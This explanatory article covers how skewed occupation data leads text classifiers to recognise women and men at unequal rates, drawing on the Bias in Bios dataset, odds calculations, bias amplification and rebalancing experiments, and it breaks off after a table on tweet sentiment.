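# How imbalanced occupation data gives classifiers unequal error rates across gender and socioeconomic groups

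## Occupation classifiers, their training data and errors counted by group

An occupation classifier is a model that assigns a person one occupation from a fixed list, based on text such as a short biography, a line from a CV or a survey answer. Developers usually train it on examples labelled with known occupations, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. These examples reflect the labour market, where few occupations have an even mix of people. Most nurses are women, for instance, and most surgeons are men. The resulting classifier tends to fail to recognise people whose group is rare in their occupation, so it correctly identifies a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. Researchers have documented this pattern extensively for gender. There is much less evidence for socioeconomic groups, and most of it concerns the wealth of a person's country, which is a poor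 proxy for the person's own income or class.

### Who uses occupation classifiers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses software to assign most of the occupation codes in its annual survey of workplace injuries and illnesses, which collects more than 200,000 free-text descriptions a year. Oh's *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (2024) describes one case, in which a "sanitation worker" mopping a gym floor slips, falls and fractures an arm. The occupation code is 37-2011, janitor, from the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's official list of jobs. When staff coded everything by hand, two experts working on the same description agreed about 70% of the time. Software assigned 26% of the occupation codes in 2014 and 89% in the 2023 survey year, though the share fell from 90% to 65% between 2019 and 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Percent of SOII codes automatically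 assigned by survey year*, 2025). The bureau began with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and in 2021 switched to a language model that it fine-tunes on its own coded cases. Oh lists possible bias from the language model's original training data among the remaining problems.

Epidemiologists also code occupations, which they use to estimate workers' exposure to hazards such as welding fumes or silica dust. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) explain that this is hard because answers are only two to four words long and must be matched to a list of hundreds or thousands of occupations. Existing tools pick the right code 46% to 79% of the time on data from the same source as their training examples, but only 17% to 26% of the time on data from elsewhere. Human coders are also inconsistent, agreeing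 with one another 44% to 89% of the time. Langezaal and colleagues list severe class imbalance, with a few very common jobs and many rare ones, among the four main obstacles. They built a system around the official definition of each job, partly so that it would not depend on how often a job had appeared in earlier data. It reached 42.6% accuracy on 36,062 real job descriptions, where human coders agree 51% to 56% of the time.

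Career researchers apply classifiers to CVs, where people describe the same job in many different ways. *STEP* (2026), a study of career-path recommendation, maps job titles in CVs to ESCO, a European list with up to 3,007 occupations at its most detailed levels. It accepts a commercial classifier's proposed occupation only above a confidence of 0.45. Otherwise it tries once more with a standardised title and a threshold of 0.85, and marks entries that fail again as "unknown". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) instead uses a language model to assign official US occupation codes to entries such as "Barista, Starbucks Coffee", with a prompt that allows a random guess where nothing fits. This difference affects error counts, because people who are hard to classify drop out of the *STEP* data but would still be given an occupation, right or wrong, under the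 second method.

Fairness researchers tend to have recruiting in mind as the use for occupation classifiers. Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*, describe LinkedIn Recruiter, which recruiters use to search for candidates and get recommendations. Some professional networks store a person's occupation in a separate field. Where no such field exists, recruiters often read candidates' websites to find out what they do, and De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) note in *Bias in Bios* that a classifier could do this instead. A surgeon whom the classifier labelled "physician" would then not appear in a search for surgeons. The experiments in *Bias in Bios* use public web pages rather than a working recruiting system, so they indicate what such a classifier would do, but not what any recruiter's software has done.

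### Building Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga and colleagues assembled the dataset that most later work uses. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted English lines that began with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the Standard Occupational Classification. They used a small sample of the archive to identify the 28 most frequent occupations, merging a few titles (an economics professor counts as a professor), and then searched sixteen snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2018 for those 28 only. They treated biographies as duplicates if they shared a first name, last name and occupation and the middle names did not conflict. Removing these left 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (a token is roughly a word).

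The researchers take the occupation label from the opening sentence of each biography, then remove that sentence from the text given to the classifier because it names the job. In their made-up example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. The rest of her biography mentions a degree from Lehigh University and long experience with patient support, diabetes and weight-loss surgery, and the classifier has to predict "nurse" from these details. It could plausibly make the mistake of predicting "surgeon" or "dietitian" instead.

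Microsoft, which hosts the code, describes each biography's gender label as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". People usually write such biographies in the third person, about themselves or someone they know, so a "she" in the text probably reflects how the subject identifies. The code also produces a second version of every biography without the person's name or obvious gender words, so researchers can compare classifiers with and without these explicit gender indicators.

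De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies (258,370) for training, 10% (39,635) for validation during development, and 25% (99,335) for testing, keeping each occupation's share the same in all three sets. They wanted large validation and test sets so that each occupation would have enough people of both genders. Even so, the rarest combinations of gender and occupation have few people in the test set, which includes only about 34 female rappers, as estimated from the published training counts.

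Totals differ between papers. Microsoft's code downloads the web text afresh, and some of it has disappeared. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used 393,423 biographies because 5,557 were no longer available. LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a widely used copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, is based on that version according to its accompanying note, but its three parts add up to 396,189. The totals differ by about 1% at most, which should matter little outside the smallest groups.

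Researchers have also used the dataset to test a newer kind of model than its creators designed it for. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gave 30,000 of the test biographies to 16 open language models, along with the list of 28 occupations. The researchers constrained each model to answer with one entry from the list and gave it no worked examples from the dataset beforehand.

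### Three kinds of imbalance

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, count the training biographies by occupation and gender. A few of their rows show the range:

| Occupation | Biographies | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 12,316 | 1,127 | 11,189 | 91% |
| Paralegal | 1,146 | 173 | 973 | 85% |
| Teacher | 10,531 | 4,188 | 6,343 | 60% |
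| Physician | 26,648 | 13,492 | 13,156 | 49% |
| Personal trainer | 928 | 505 | 423 | 46% |
| Professor | 76,748 | 42,130 | 34,618 | 45% |
| Surgeon | 8,829 | 7,521 | 1,308 | 15% |
| Rapper | 911 | 823 | 88 | 10% |

Men are the majority in 20 of the 28 occupations and women in the other eight. Only six occupations have between 40% and 60% women, but these six, which include professor and physician, account for almost half of all the biographies.

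These counts are uneven in three ways. Within-occupation skew means that the groups have unequal shares of a single occupation, as when 91% of nurses are women. (Han and colleagues call this "stereotyping", although it describes counts, not beliefs.) Class imbalance means that occupations have unequal numbers of examples, regardless of group. The full dataset has 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers, a ratio of 84 to 1. Unequal overall group size means that one group is larger than the other across the whole dataset. This difference is mild here, as LabHC gives 53.9% men and 46.1% women.

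In symbols, with y for the occupation and z for the group, class imbalance concerns P(y), the share of each occupation. Overall group size is P(z). Within-occupation skew is P(z | y), the share of each group among people in a given occupation. One equation links them:

P(z) = Σ P(y) × P(z | y), summing over all occupations y.

A dataset can have equal numbers of women and men, and occupations of equal size, even though every occupation is skewed. For example, if one occupation has 90 women and 10 men and another has 10 women and 90 men, the dataset has 100 of each. Recruiting more women or men until the totals match therefore doesn't necessarily remove the skew within occupations. However, if women make up 30% of the whole dataset, they must be a minority in at least one occupation, so unequal totals do imply skew.

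A classifier may do badly on one combination of occupation and group because the group is rare within the occupation or because there are few examples in absolute terms, and a remedy for one need not help with the other. Surgeons are heavily skewed towards men, but they are fairly common in the dataset, so the training data still includes 1,308 female surgeons. Personal trainers split almost evenly by gender, but there are so few of them that only 423 are women. Female rappers have both problems. Male professors outnumber male rappers 51 to 1, which is class imbalance, and male rappers outnumber female rappers 9 to 1, which is skew. Together, these ratios give nearly 480 male professors for every female rapper.

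### True positive rates and what overall accuracy hides

The simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained uses a bag of words. It represents each biography as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, which is one if the word occurs and zero if it doesn't, so it ignores word order and repetition. Training fits a separate logistic regression for each of the 28 occupations, giving every word a weight for or against that occupation. To classify a new biography, the model adds up the weights of its words for each occupation and picks the occupation with the highest score. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated this on their copy of the data, 78.2% of the predictions were correct.

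A figure like that leaves open who the other fifth are. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore computed a true positive rate (TPR) for each gender in each occupation: of the people who truly have the job, the share whom the classifier assigns to it. For group g and occupation y,

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y),

where Y is the true occupation, Ŷ the predicted one and G the person's group. The TPR gap is the difference between two groups' rates in the same occupation. With names and pronouns left in the text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. It missed well under a third of the men and close to half of the women.

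A classifier with no such gap in any occupation satisfies equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that Han and colleagues trace to 2016 work by Moritz Hardt and others. Most fairness criteria assume a yes-or-no decision with one favourable outcome, such as loan approval. Han and colleagues apply equal opportunity to many occupations by treating each in turn as the favourable outcome and the rest as unfavourable.

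Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, so that the classifier does not wrongly label one group's members as surgeons more often than the other's. Demographic parity requires the classifier to label equal shares of women and men as nurses, whatever their real jobs. On Bias in Bios, a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity, since about 9% of the women and under 1% of the men are nurses, but it would satisfy equal opportunity. Equal opportunity also fits the recruiting case, where the person who loses out is the surgeon whom the search fails to find. However, it does not count the people whom the classifier wrongly adds to an occupation.

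Comparing overall accuracy for women with overall accuracy for men might seem simpler. The trouble is that a group's overall accuracy is an average of its TPRs, weighted by how its members spread over the occupations:

Accuracy(g) = Σ P(y | g) × TPR(g, y), summing over all occupations y.

A group's overall accuracy gives the most weight to the jobs its members most often hold, and the classifier tends to recognise the group well in those jobs. Suppose that 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are surgeons. If the classifier correctly labels 90% of female nurses and male surgeons but only 50% of male nurses and female surgeons, it gets 82 women and 82 men right. Overall accuracy is the same for women and men, even though there is a 40-point gap between them in each occupation.

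The problem is worse in occupations with few women, because errors there barely change accuracy for women as a whole. Female surgeons are about 1% of the women in Bias in Bios. If the bag-of-words classifier had recognised them as often as it did male surgeons, that accuracy would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to stand out in a table of results. Missing every female rapper would lower it by less than 0.1 points.

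Researchers therefore also summarise the gaps, usually by their root mean square (RMS). They square each occupation's TPR gap, average the squares and take the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. For the bag-of-words classifier that was right 78.2% of the time, Ravfogel and colleagues report an RMS gap of 20.3 percentage points between men and women. In their paper on MABEL, a method for reducing gender bias in language models, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) report both accuracy by gender and the RMS gap, which is safer than reporting only one.

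### What the dataset leaves out

Using only two gender categories is a simplification, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it erases people who fit neither. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also uses two categories, because its baseline, official US employment data, has only two. Neither paper supports any estimate of error rates for non-binary people. Inferring gender from pronouns also assumes that the subject, or someone who knows the subject, wrote the text, which nobody can be sure of with web pages.

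All the biographies are in English. In their survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most fairness datasets are too, and they point out that languages with grammatical gender, such as French and Spanish, raise problems of their own. Many job titles and adjectives in those languages have masculine and feminine forms, so deleting the pronouns from a French biography would leave far more gender information in the text than deleting them from an English one. Results on "scrubbed" English biographies therefore may not carry over.

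People with online biographies do not represent the whole workforce either. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems reasonable for gender, since they compare men and women who share an occupation and all have online biographies. But it seriously limits what the data can show about socioeconomic groups. The 28 occupations run from accountant to yoga teacher, and most are professional or artistic. They do not include cleaners, drivers, farm workers or shop assistants, so there would be no correct label for the injured janitor in the government survey. The original dataset also does not record income or class, and the economic status label that later researchers added reflects only whether a person's country is wealthy. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought socioeconomic bias likely and suggested that their method could measure it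 if the group information were available.

Each person has one occupation label, taken from a self-description such as "is a surgeon". A surgeon who teaches at a university could open with either title, and the rest of the biography might read much the same. Some counted errors are therefore cases where the classifier chose the person's other true occupation. This ambiguity creates a TPR gap only if it affects men and women differently, and without a second label, the dataset can't show whether it does. Zhang and colleagues raise a broader concern that the writing in any fairness dataset of natural text may already carry social bias, which makes it hard to tell whether a gap comes from the model or the data.

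## How gender cues become evidence about occupation

A classifier can learn to use gender without being programmed to do so. Training rewards correct labels, and because occupations in the training data are skewed by gender, the word "she" helps predict the correct label. When a text leaves the occupation in doubt, a model that makes the best use of its evidence can therefore predict different occupations for a woman and a man whose descriptions are otherwise identical. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large this effect can be.

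### The odds of nurse against surgeon

Suppose that a biography belongs to either a nurse or a surgeon. Let t be its text without any gender indicators, and c the gender cue, such as "she". If cue and text are independent among people in the same occupation, then

P(nurse | t, c) / P(surgeon | t, c) = [P(nurse) / P(surgeon)] × [P(t | nurse) / P(t | surgeon)] × [P(c | nurse) / P(c | surgeon)].

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after reading the biography. The right side contains the prior odds (the number of nurses per surgeon), the strength of the text evidence, and the cue's likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the cue is among nurses than among surgeons.

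The training counts that Han and colleagues published supply two of these factors. With 12,316 nurses and 8,829 surgeons, the prior odds are 1.39. "She" fits 11,189 of the nurses (90.8%) and 1,308 of the surgeons (14.8%), a likelihood ratio of 6.13. "He" fits 1,127 nurses (9.2%) and 7,521 surgeons (85.2%), a ratio of 0.107. Now suppose that the text favours surgeon by 3 to 1, so that its factor is one third:

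| Gender cue | Odds of nurse before the text | Odds after the text | Probability of nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 8.55 | 2.85 | 74% |
| None | 1.39 | 0.46 | 32% |
| "He" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5% |

Given identical text, a classifier that picks the more likely label would call the woman a nurse and the man a surgeon. This hypothetical example shows how a TPR gap can arise. The classifier labels a female surgeon correctly only if her text favours surgeon by more than 8.6 to 1, but it labels a male surgeon correctly even if his text favours nurse by up to 6.7 to 1. It labels a male nurse correctly only if his text favours nurse by more than 6.7 to 1.

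Using the cue also raises a classifier's accuracy. Among nurses and surgeons whose text favours surgeon by exactly 3 to 1, a classifier without the cue does best by labelling everyone a surgeon, which is right for 68% of them. With the cue, it labels the women as nurses and the men as surgeons and is right for 87%, but it mislabels every female surgeon in the group.

How strongly a gender cue affects a prediction depends on which occupations the classifier is choosing between. Although physicians are almost evenly split by gender (49% are women), "she" is 3.3 times as common among physicians as among surgeons. The pronoun would therefore make a classifier more likely to label a female surgeon with an ambiguous biography as a physician.

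The independence assumption is a simplification. Someone called Nancy is nearly always "she", so multiplying by separate ratios for the name and the pronoun would count the same evidence twice. The rest of the text can also carry information about gender. If female surgeons mention a husband more often than male surgeons do, the pronoun adds less than the calculation suggests. The exact formula replaces the last factor with P(c | t, nurse) / P(c | t, surgeon), which a table of counts doesn't provide. Logistic regression handles the overlap better than plain multiplication, because training sets the weights of all the words together. Its weight for "she" is roughly the logarithm of the factor the pronoun contributes beyond the other words.

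### What happened when researchers swapped the pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested three classifiers on the biographies. The first was the bag-of-words model. The second represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of words with similar uses, then averaged the embeddings in a biography and fed the result to logistic regression. The third was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words forwards and backwards and combines their representations using attention weights. These weights add up to one and set how much each word's representation contributes to the prediction.

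With names and pronouns in the text, all three classifiers recognised women better, relative to men, in occupations with more women. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap was 0.85 for bag of words, 0.86 for word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network, where 1 would mean that all points lie exactly on a rising line. The occupations include surgeons, whose gap was 16.5 points. These correlations measure how consistent the relationship is, but not how wide the gaps are or whether the classifiers' use of pronouns produced the pattern.

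To isolate the effect of pronouns, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies, swapped every "he" for "she" and so on, and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with bag of words (about 5,500 people), 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. Some of these changes may come from removing the names rather than swapping the pronouns, and some replace one wrong prediction with another. Still, the low percentages fit the odds calculation, in which the gender cue changes the prediction only when the rest of the text leaves the occupation uncertain.

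The researchers then looked at people whom the bag-of-words classifier got wrong with their own pronouns and right with the other gender's. These were the most frequent confusions:

| Group | True occupation | Predicted with own pronouns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Rapper | Model | 14.7% |
| Women | Pastor | Teacher | 8.5% |
| Women | Software engineer | Professor | 6.5% |
| Women | Surgeon | Professor | 4.8% |
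| Women | Surgeon | Physician | 3.8% |
| Men | Paralegal | Attorney | 7.1% |
| Men | Interior designer | Architect | 4.7% |
| Men | Dietitian | Professor | 4.3% |
| Men | Interior designer | Photographer | 3.5% |
| Men | Yoga teacher | Teacher | 3.3% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues define these shares as percentages of the biographies that the swap corrected, but the numbers don't fit that definition. For any one occupation, the shares would have to add up to 100% across 27 possible wrong labels, so the largest would be at least 3.7%, yet the fifth-largest figure for men is 3.3%. The figures look more like percentages of all the women or men in the occupation. If so, the figure for female rappers represents five of about 34 women.

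The errors are in the direction expected from the training counts. Female models outnumber female rappers by 46 to 1, whereas male models and male rappers are about equally common (840 and 823). There are 76 male attorneys for every male paralegal, but only eight female attorneys for every female paralegal.

### Deleting names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms, then retrained all three classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the TPR gaps shrank. But some occupations still had very large gaps, and the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell only to 0.74 for bag of words, 0.71 for word embeddings and 0.74 for the neural network.

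Removing gender cues lowers accuracy more when the data are more skewed. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used only the physicians and surgeons, and kept just a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a far stronger clue to occupation. When they then anonymised the gender words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.8% for their simplest model and from 97.2% to 95.0% for BERT, a widely used language model.

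The remaining gaps are possible because scrubbed biographies still contain information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not help predict gender, and trained models to predict gender from the scrubbed text. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers could not simply delete more words, because many words correlate with gender to some degree.

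Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, isolated the pronouns' contribution in another way. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on ordinary biographies, then multiplied its weights for gender words by different numbers. Larger multipliers widened the TPR gaps and negative ones mostly reversed them, which is direct evidence that these weights cause part of the gap. With a multiplier of zero, swapping pronouns necessarily had no effect, but most occupations still had a gap between real women and real men. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model at this point, so it could not shift weight onto other gendered words. The remaining gap came from the weights it had already learned for ordinary vocabulary.

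### Proxies, or differences in the work

A proxy is a feature that lets a model infer gender when explicit gender indicators are absent. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a neural network's attention weights to look for proxies. They first added up the attention that the gender-predicting network gave to each word, and the same five words received the most in run after run: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then compared how much attention the occupation classifier gave to these words when trained with and without explicit gender indicators. Without them, its attention to "women" was higher for every occupation. The shift for "husband" and "wife" was smaller. The network trained without the indicators even gave a lot of attention to "she" when the researchers put the pronoun back at test time. The researchers attribute this to the embeddings, which connect "she" to related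 words in the training text.

This is suggestive, but attention is weak evidence of what drives a prediction. Pruthi and colleagues showed that a classifier can rely on gender words while giving them almost no attention. Attention weights also apply to representations that already contain information from neighbouring words, so weight on "women" may partly reflect the words around it. Because the weights must add to one, deleting the pronouns would raise the average weight of the remaining words. Comparing gendered words with neutral ones would show how much of the rise is specific to gendered words. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found attention to "women" in occupations with little or no TPR gap, so a model can use gender without producing a gap.

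They also raise a rival explanation in their discussion, which is that women and men with the same job title may specialise in different things or describe themselves differently. If female surgeons wrote more often about clinics and patient education, and male surgeons about operations, the classifier would miss more of the women because their text resembles a physician's. It would equally miss a man who wrote the same words. In the odds formula, such differences change the text evidence, whereas a proxy acts as an indirect gender cue. The harm to a missed surgeon may be the same, but the remedies differ. Suppressing gender information would help against proxies, while specialisation calls for a classifier that accounts for the variety of work within the occupation.

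Some evidence favours the rival explanation for particular jobs. In the bag-of-words model of Chen and colleagues, female architects, filmmakers and pastors had higher TPRs than their male colleagues, even though men dominate all three occupations and the female gender words counted against these labels. Something else in the women's biographies must have outweighed those words.

To tell the two explanations apart in general, a researcher could compare women and men with the same specialism, since a gap caused by specialisation should then disappear, but Bias in Bios has no labels for specialisms. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng and Mackey (2021), with co-authors including De-Arteaga, instead looked only at words that have nothing to do with the job. They trained a model to score how typical a scrubbed biography is of women's biographies, after weighting the data so that occupation gave no clue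 to gender. Then, among women in the same occupation, they correlated this score with the probability that a classifier gave to the correct job. Because this comparison includes only women, the result can't be a simple difference between the sexes.

In male-dominated occupations, women whose biographies read more like men's tended to get higher probabilities. Without mitigation, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the reward for feminine wording was 0.80 for bag of words, 0.85 for word embeddings and 0.46 for BERT. Some gendered words are legitimate evidence of occupation. For example, "computer" is slightly masculine in these biographies but is also a good reason to predict "software engineer". Cheng and Mackey therefore built a stricter score for each occupation that excluded every word significantly more frequent in that occupation among both women and men, which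 left about 40% of the vocabulary. With this score, the correlations fell to 0.52 for bag of words, 0.60 for word embeddings and −0.04 for BERT.

The two simpler classifiers seem to respond to gendered wording that is irrelevant to the job, which is consistent with proxy use. But much of the original association comes from words that are both gendered and occupational, and for those words the two explanations are hard to separate. The result for BERT is harder to interpret. BERT may rely less on proxies, or it may pick up cues from context that this test cannot detect because the gender score uses averaged word embeddings.

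Another check is to train on data in which gender doesn't predict occupation, which should make proxies useless. When Cheng and Mackey weighted women and men equally within every occupation, the correlation for bag of words hardly changed with the full vocabulary (0.79) and fell modestly with the irrelevant words alone (0.44). For word embeddings, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.32. Proxies alone would not explain why the correlations persist, which suggests that differences in specialisation or self-description account for part of the pattern. As before, the correlations measure how regular the pattern is, not how large, so they could stay high even if the effect shrank.

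### Predictions more skewed than the data

In the nurse and surgeon example, 26% of the women with the ambiguous text are surgeons, but the classifier labels none of them a surgeon. This is bias amplification, which means that a model's predictions are more skewed than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of bias amplification for models that describe photographs. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that unequal prediction rates do not count as amplification if they match the training data.

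The cooking figures don't carry over directly to occupation classifiers, because the photograph model predicted the person's gender as well as the activity. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found how much this can matter. Men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Yet the model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men. The error lay mainly in its guesses about gender, and an occupation classifier makes no such guesses. Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure each direction separately. For the influence of group g on the prediction of occupation y, the basic quantity is

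Δ(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g) − P(Y = y | G = g).

A positive Δ, the difference between predicted and actual rates, counts as amplification if the occupation is already more common in that group than overall, and a negative Δ counts if it is less common. *DPA* (2024) proposes a newer measure that still targets this difference.

The difference equals the share of the group whom the classifier wrongly adds to the occupation, minus the share whom it wrongly leaves out. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) splits amplification similarly in automated scoring, where it arises when the model more often gives undeserved high scores to other students and more often withholds deserved ones from English learners. Because the two kinds of error can cancel out, a TPR gap can occur without amplification. If a classifier missed 100 female surgeons and wrongly called 100 other women surgeons, women's TPR would fall but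 Δ would be zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues report a related figure that counts only correct predictions. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those whom the classifier recognised.

Some amplification comes from having to choose one label. A model may correctly estimate a 26% chance that a woman is a surgeon but still output "nurse" every time. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured this on the same kind of photograph task. Average amplification was 9.7 percentage points in the model's top answers and 3.2 points in its probabilities. Adjusting the probabilities removed almost all of the amplification there but left 6.7 points in the top answers. Most of the amplification in this case came from the forced choice.

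In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved that even the best possible classifier amplifies in this way when its evidence is weak. They considered two classes whose features follow bell curves and are independent within each class. The classifier's tendency to over-predict the more common class then depends only on how much more common that class is and how many standard deviations separate the class averages. If the classes are equally common, it doesn't over-predict either one. If one class makes up three quarters of the cases and the averages are only 0.5 standard deviations apart, the classifier predicts that class about 99% of the time.

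Their result concerns classes, not social groups, but it also applies within a group, since nurses far outnumber surgeons among women and the reverse holds among men. Combining it with the counts from Bias in Bios gives another illustration. It assumes that the text is equally informative for women and men, and that surgeons are 10.5% of the women in the two jobs:

| Distance D between nurse and surgeon texts | Female surgeons recognised | Male surgeons recognised | Women labelled surgeons |
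|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 97% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 78% | 98% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 93% | 99% | 10.2% |

The skew in the data is the same in every row, but the gap between women and men falls from 94 points to 6 as the text distinguishes the jobs better. Short or vague biographies should therefore produce the largest gaps, particularly between similar occupations. Wang and Russakovsky point out the limiting case, in which a classifier with perfect accuracy has no amplification.

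Leino and colleagues also found a cause that better training can remove. When examples are few, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of these features indicate one class than the other, their combined effect makes the model predict that class too often, even when both are equally common. The error shrinks as training data grow. In biographies, words such as "husband" could plausibly be such features, although Leino and colleagues did not test occupations.

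Bias amplification also depends on how easily a model can detect the group. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted the colours of some images to create artificial groups, so they could control how strongly group and class were related. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and in those cases it was strongest early in training. It was absent when group and class were unrelated. Very small and very large models amplified more than those in between. Pronouns are among the easiest features of a text to detect, so gender appears to be easier to recognise than occupation in unscrubbed biographies. This is far less clear for scrubbed ones, which would fit the smaller gaps after scrubbing. Both inferences extrapolate from images to text.

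*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why models rely on easy features early in training. In the data it analyzes, the correct label depends on two features in combination, while a third, the shortcut, agrees with the label most of the time. Gradient training learns the shortcut first. A classifier that used only the shortcut would have high average accuracy but misclassify every example where the shortcut and the label disagree. Gender would be a similar shortcut for nurses and surgeons. Labelling every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon is right for 88% of the people in the two jobs, but wrong for every female surgeon and male nurse.

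Under a broader definition of amplification, a model can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare one model trained on two groups together with separate models trained on each group. They define amplification as a larger difference in error between the groups under the joint model than under the separate models. In their theory, this can happen even if the groups are the same size and no misleading feature links group to label, provided that the groups differ in other ways, such as how their features relate to the correct answer. Models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the difference, and did so more with longer training or weaker regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Smaller models generally reduced it. The theory covers simplified linear models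 that predict a number, not an occupation, so it can't be used to choose a safe model size for an occupation classifier. It does imply that two classifiers trained on the same biographies could have different error gaps.

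## Which imbalance causes the gap: group shares, group sizes or class sizes

Bias in Bios has within-occupation skew, class imbalance and unequal group sizes, so a classifier's errors alone can't show which one causes its TPR gaps. Researchers separate them by changing the make-up of the training data while keeping the test set fixed. Their results suggest that within-occupation skew is the main cause. Class imbalance seems to create little gap by itself, and the overall size of a group matters mostly when examples are scarce. However, the experiments that best isolate each imbalance use tweets, and the biography experiments are harder to interpret.

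### Rebalancing the biographies by degrees

Han and colleagues start from the real distribution of the training data, P, choose a target distribution, Q, and mix the two:

P′(y, z) = (1 − α) P(y, z) + α Q(y, z),

where y is the occupation and z the gender. Setting α to 0 gives the original data, 1 gives the balanced target, and 2 reverses the original imbalance.

The data can be rebalanced toward two targets. Conditional balance removes only the gender skew, making every occupation half women and half men without changing the occupations' sizes. Under this target, women's share of nurses falls from 0.9 at α = 0 to 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.1 at α = 2. Joint balance also removes the class imbalance by making the occupations equally large, so each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender supplies 1/56 of the data.

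For each value of α, the researchers drew about 30,000 training biographies and trained a small neural network on top of BERT without changing BERT's weights. The test set always kept the original mix. Their fairness score is 1 minus the RMS gap, so a classifier with no TPR gaps scores 1.

Under joint balance, the unmitigated model became fairer as α rose from 0 to 1, where the data are balanced, then much less fair as α rose towards 2. Its accuracy did not improve between 0 and 1 and fell substantially beyond 1. Reversing the imbalance therefore reopened the gaps, and there would be no obvious reason for this if women's biographies were simply harder to classify everywhere.

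But joint balance changes a lot at once. Going by the published counts, a sample of 30,000 would include about 10 female rappers at α = 0 and 536 at α = 1, and about 4,900 male professors at α = 0 and 536 at α = 1. Since the full training set has only 88 female rappers, the balanced sample repeats each of them about six times. At α = 2, the formula gives a negative share to every cell with more than about 9,200 biographies in the full training set, and Han and colleagues set negative shares to zero. That removes every professor and every physician from the training data. Those two occupations make up about 40% of the test set, so accuracy was almost certain to drop.

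Conditional balance is the better test of skew. Under it, the unmitigated model and nearly all the models with a fairness intervention had similar accuracy, and most of the models with an intervention also kept their fairness steady as the skew changed. Han and colleagues did not report a fairness figure for the unmitigated model under conditional balance, so the biography results don't measure how much of the improvement under joint balance came from removing skew.

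### Changing skew and class size separately

Tweets allow a cleaner test than occupation data because, with only two classes and two groups, researchers can change one kind of imbalance while holding the others fixed. The classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad, with labels taken from the author's emoji. The groups are Black and white authors, inferred from the variety of English in the tweet.

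Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, kept equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and changed only the skew. When Black authors wrote 80% of the happy tweets, white authors wrote 80% of the sad ones, so the two groups also stayed equal in size. The test set was balanced throughout. For the unmitigated model they found:

| Black authors' share of happy tweets | F-score | Fairness | Average gap between groups |
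|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 13 points |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 21 points |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 30 points |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 39 points |

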